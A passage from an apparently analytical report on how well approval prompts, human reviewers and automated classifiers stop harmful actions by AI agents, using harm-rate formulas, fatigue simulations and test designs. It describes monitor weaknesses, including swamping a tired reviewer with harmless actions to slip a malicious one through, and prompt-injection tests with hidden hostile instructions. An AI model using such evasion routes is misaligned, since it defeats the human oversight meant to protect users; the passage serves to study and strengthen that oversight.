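Even a perfect reviewer leaves 4 harmful outcomes per 1,000 tasks, because the other 40% of attempts trigger no prompt. Adding prompts helps much only if reviewers catch a good share of the harmful actions they are shown. If every harmful action in every session triggered a prompt, the rate would fall from 6.4 to 4.0 with reviewers like Yan's participants, but only from 9.2 to 8.6 with reviewers like Anthropic's testers.

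An organisation can also work backwards from the harm rate it is willing to accept, *t*. The catch rate it needs is

*c* = (1 − *t*/*r*) / (*s* × *q*)

Its reviewers would have to catch a third of the dangerous actions they see to get down to 8 harmful outcomes per 1,000 tasks, and 83% to reach 5. No reviewer could bring the rate below 4 unless *s* or *q* changed. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to test whether an agent is ready for a company to deploy. It reports the weakest reviewer performance at which the agent would still qualify, which the company can compare with its own staff's performance.

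The unsupervised rate is uncertain too. If 10 of 1,000 test tasks end in harmful outcomes, the true rate is probably between 5 and 18 per 1,000. That range is much wider than the gap between 9.2 and 6.4, so a small test can leave more uncertainty about the agent than about its reviewers.

### What the terms have to count

*s* is a share of harmful attempts, so estimating it by counting sessions can give the wrong answer. If people turn off approval for their longest and riskiest jobs, the quarter of sessions without approval prompts might contain half of the harmful attempts. With *s* at 0.5 and a catch rate of 0.597, the harm rate would be 7.6 instead of 6.4.

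Counting completed harm is also misleading because reviewers have already stopped some attempts. Under the original assumptions and the higher catch rate, sessions without approval would account for 25% of attempts but 39% of harm. The 80 reports of automatic approval among the 290 in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* therefore can't be used directly to calculate *s*.

The formula also leaves out automatic blocks. For Yan's rule-writers, it predicts that 73% of the overreach would go ahead, but only 60% did, because "never" rules blocked some actions without a user prompt. For a deployment with such rules or a classifier, the formula needs an extra term for the actions they block.

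A monitor that filters what the reviewer sees can lower *q*. In a separate test, the monitor behind Hossain and colleagues' most helpful prompt detected 89% of the violations. People who saw that prompt refused 76% of malicious requests. If reviewers see only what the monitor detects, the monitor and reviewers together would stop about 68% of malicious requests (0.89 × 0.76).

The catch rate depends on which harms the agent attempts. Yan's participants who reviewed every action refused 79% of public posts but only 12% of calls to the airport. An agent that attempted the two equally often would face a catch rate of about 46%, and one that made nine calls for every post would face about 19%. Calculating the risk of each kind of harm separately and adding the results is therefore better, especially when some harms are much more serious than others.

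Only refusals of the harmful step should count towards *c*, because counting every refusal can make a weak approver look like a strong safeguard. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested automated approvers on coding tasks and found that one, TS-Guard, blocked at least one command in 87% of the tasks. But it blocked the command that caused the harm in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks, and its false-block rate on matched harmless versions of those tasks was also 8.8%.

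The formula would overstate lasting harm for an agent that often undoes its own mistakes after acting. *Shall We Approve?* also tested YoloFS, which has no approver but lets the agent revert its changes. Of the 66 dangerous runs in which the agent reverted something, 3 ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it didn't.

### Several approvals in one attempt

Some harms take several steps, and a reviewer who refuses any one of them may stop the whole attempt. Suppose an attempt needs five approvals, and the reviewer has a 13.6% chance of noticing the danger each time, whatever happened before. The chance of stopping the attempt is

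1 − (1 − 0.136)^5 ≈ 0.52

But if 13.6% of reviewers always notice and the rest never do, five prompts would stop 13.6% of attempts, the same as one prompt. Anthropic's experiment fits both possibilities, because each tester saw only one planted command.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Engineers face a similar problem when they estimate the chance that a nuclear plant operator makes two mistakes in a row. A standard method from 1983, THERP, sorts pairs of actions into five levels of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the levels into one equation:

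P(miss after a miss) = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*

Here *k* is the chance of a miss if the two actions are independent, and *a* ranges from 0 for independent failures to 1 for completely shared ones. The table applies the equation to five prompts in a row. The harm rates depend on the earlier assumptions and on one more, that a harmful attempt triggers either all five prompts or none.

| Dependence (*a*) | Stopped if *c* is 0.136 | Harm per 1,000 tasks | Stopped if *c* is 0.597 | Harm per 1,000 tasks |
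|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 6.9 | 99% | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 7.9 | 90% | 4.6 |
| 1 | 14% | 9.2 | 60% | 6.4 |

Nobody has measured *a* for people who approve agents' actions. Yang and Park estimated it for students operating a simulated reactor and got values from 0.2 to 1 across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate comes from 12 to 16 trials, with only one or two cases in which both actions failed, so the values are very rough.

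Anthropic's counts allow an estimate for a different pair, a person and a classifier that review the same command. At least one of them caught 89.6% of the planted commands, compared with the 90.5% expected if their misses were independent. The testers add so little to the classifier's catches that even strong dependence would hardly change this total, so the small gap doesn't show that their misses were nearly independent. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, which gives an *a* of about 0.6. With so few refusals, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

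One person's misses at five prompts are probably even more closely related, because the same tiredness or gap in knowledge affects all five. It is less clear whether a developer who misses a dangerous action at a prompt is also likely to miss a fault when reviewing the finished code. Wu and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied the two kinds of review separately.

All of these figures are for attempts that end at the first refusal. If the agent tries another route after each refusal, the reviewer sees more prompts and has more chances to miss a harmful action.

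### When more prompts lower the catch rate

The formula treats *q* and *c* as independent, but reviewers may give worse answers when a system asks more often. Suppose asking about every action raises *q* from 0.8 to 1 but tires reviewers enough to lower *c* from 0.60 to 0.45. In sessions with approval, the share of harmful attempts that reviewers stop would fall from 48% to 45%.

Time is one limit on human supervision, because reviewers can check outputs carefully only if the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs is no more than the time they have (*Flow-by-Flow*, 2026). Hossain and colleagues' participants took a median of 33 seconds per request with the most helpful prompt, so a developer with an hour a day for review could check about 108 requests at that pace. *Flow-by-Flow* also cites evidence that when promotions left patent examiners fewer hours per application, they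 searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid.

The reviewer's attention may set a tighter limit. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request until it reaches 20%. A language model scored 125 coding-agent actions for risk, and Turan varied the score needed to send an action to the reviewer.

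With a capacity of 25 requests, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best setting sent the reviewer 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending fewer let too many dangerous actions past the scoring model, and sending more tired the reviewer. With a capacity of 50, the best setting sent 72% of actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw everything.

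Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. Two-thirds of the actions were dangerous by Turan's own labels, a far higher share than in ordinary work. Assuming that the reviewer starts out perfect is also very optimistic, since the catch rate of Anthropic's testers started at about 17% and fell to about 5%.

If the drop really comes from fatigue, those measured rates are still a reason to ask reviewers about fewer commands. A filter that kept reviewers catching 17% of the dangerous commands they saw would do at least as well as late-session review of everything, provided it passed on about 30% or more of the dangerous commands. But both safeguards are weak, because even a fresh reviewer would miss five in six of the dangerous commands they saw.

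An attacker could also exploit reviewer fatigue by surrounding one malicious action with harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a system that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A system that sent 26% delayed fatigue until there were about 100 harmless actions, but with enough of them it let the malicious action through just as often.

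### When the person wants the harm

The formula gives the wrong answer when the operator intends the harm. Such an operator approves the harmful step, so *c* is close to zero and the calculated harm rate is close to *r*. But *r* measures how often an agent causes harm that nobody asked for, whereas this operator asks for the harm, can help when the agent gets stuck, and may also use the agent unskillfully.

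The better calculation compares the success rates of the person alone, the model alone and the person with the model. The model's contribution is the difference between how often people succeed with it and without it. These invented cases show how much the model's success rate alone can differ from its contribution.

| Invented case | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model | Extra successes per 100 attempts |
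|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who helps an agent when it gets stuck | 20% | 25% | 50% | 30 |
| Novice who copies messages to and from a chatbot | 2% | 40% | 15% | 13 |
| Novice doing laboratory work | 5% | 60% (written test) | 7% | 2 |
| Expert doing a familiar task | 60% | 50% | 62% | 2 |

The model's score underestimates the risk from the expert who helps a stuck agent, because the pair succeed twice as often as the model alone. For now, it overestimates the risk from the novice using a chatbot. That could change quickly, because a novice who switched to an agent and let it run could expect to succeed 40% of the time.

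The laboratory novice can't let the model take over, so a written test score of 60% is far too high as an estimate of the danger. For the expert on a familiar task, a score of 50% is fairly close to the expert's success rate with the model, but it is a poor measure of how much harm the model adds.

An average can also hide the most capable people, who matter most. A 15% success rate among novices could mean that a tenth of them succeed 90% of the time and the rest about 7%. The model's 40% would then greatly understate what the most capable group could do. To estimate harm from success rates, an evaluator also needs to know how many people would try, which none of these tests measures.

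### What evaluators would have to publish

For accidents, evaluators should report how many tasks the agent attempted, how many harmful actions it took and of what kind, and which safeguards were on. They should also publish the commands, or share sensitive ones only with other testers. Anyone with the commands could run them through a product's permission rules and count how many would trigger a prompt, so they could estimate *q* without human participants.

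Only the companies that run the agents can measure *s* well. They would have to count harmful attempts in sessions with and without approval, including attempts that a person or classifier stopped. Their sample would also need to include sessions that the safety system hadn't flagged.

A single success rate also doesn't measure how easy an agent's mistakes are to find. Chatrath and colleagues tested agents on 750 audits of patient records. Each agent stated its confidence, and the less confident answers went to a human reviewer. Without review, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5%. Reaching 76% reliability required human review of 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

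Two agents that are equally accurate on their own can produce different results under supervision. In an example with invented numbers, both agents are right in 72.5% of cases, and human reviewers, who are right in 85%, take over the 30% of cases in which each agent is least confident. The first agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong, so it might be right in 80% of the cases it keeps, which makes the combined accuracy 81.5%. The second agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, so it is right in 72.5% of the cases it keeps, and the combined accuracy is about 76%. Chatrath and colleagues had to assume the reviewers' accuracy in their study, and a company using the method would need to measure it.

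For misuse, Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to publish all three success rates with confidence intervals. Current practice falls well short. Of the nine public evaluations of harmful tasks they reviewed, four gave no sample size and only one released its data. They also want researchers to report how much training participants had, what tools surrounded the model and how long people could practise, because each could change the result.

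### Tests that would measure the missing numbers

#### Planted errors

To measure the catch rate, an organisation can run a test like Anthropic's during real work, but each reviewer should see more than one planted command. Two would be enough to show whether the same people notice every time or each decision is independent. Among 1,000 people like Anthropic's testers, about 18 would refuse both commands if their decisions were independent, and 136 would if the same people always noticed.

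The planted requests should come at random points in a session, cover several kinds of harm, and be mixed with harmless requests that look similar. Hossain and colleagues mixed harmful and harmless requests, and also accounted for the correlation between decisions by the same person, since 960 decisions from 80 people carry less information than 960 decisions from 960 people.

The organisation should also repeat the test, in case reviewers lose skill over time as Mitchell and colleagues expect.

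Similar tests work for automated reviewers. The AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to test Anthropic's classifier. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Holding back some attacks made it harder for Anthropic to improve the score by tuning the classifier to the test.

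#### Paired trials

Comparing runs without approval to runs where a script approves everything can show whether an approval step changes what the agent proposes, which planted errors can't show. Adding a group with real reviewers would also show how much harm they stop. If the harm rates were 10 per 1,000 tasks without approval, 12 with the script and 9 with real reviewers, the approval step would have made the agent propose riskier actions, and the reviewers would have stopped a quarter of the resulting harm. A trial without the script would show only a 10% reduction and couldn't separate the two effects.

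Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran a comparison of this kind with an automated reviewer. It tested agents on 72 scenarios in which outsiders had hidden hostile instructions, with ten attempts at each. The attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.8% with automatic review, so review cut successful attacks by about 69%. Such a comparison measures the whole effect without separate estimates of *q* and *c*.

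Serious accidents are rare, so detecting a difference in their rate takes many tasks. Evaluators would need about 10,000 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 10 per 1,000 from 6.4 per 1,000, and more than 200,000 to distinguish 10 from 9.2. Human reviewers could hardly handle the larger number. Trials with people should therefore use tasks that often lead agents into mistakes, such as those with vague instructions, and the overall accident rate should be estimated from unsupervised runs and company records.

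For misuse, the trial should give the standalone model the same tools, time and number of attempts as the people who use it. It should also include novices who direct an agent rather than consult a chatbot.
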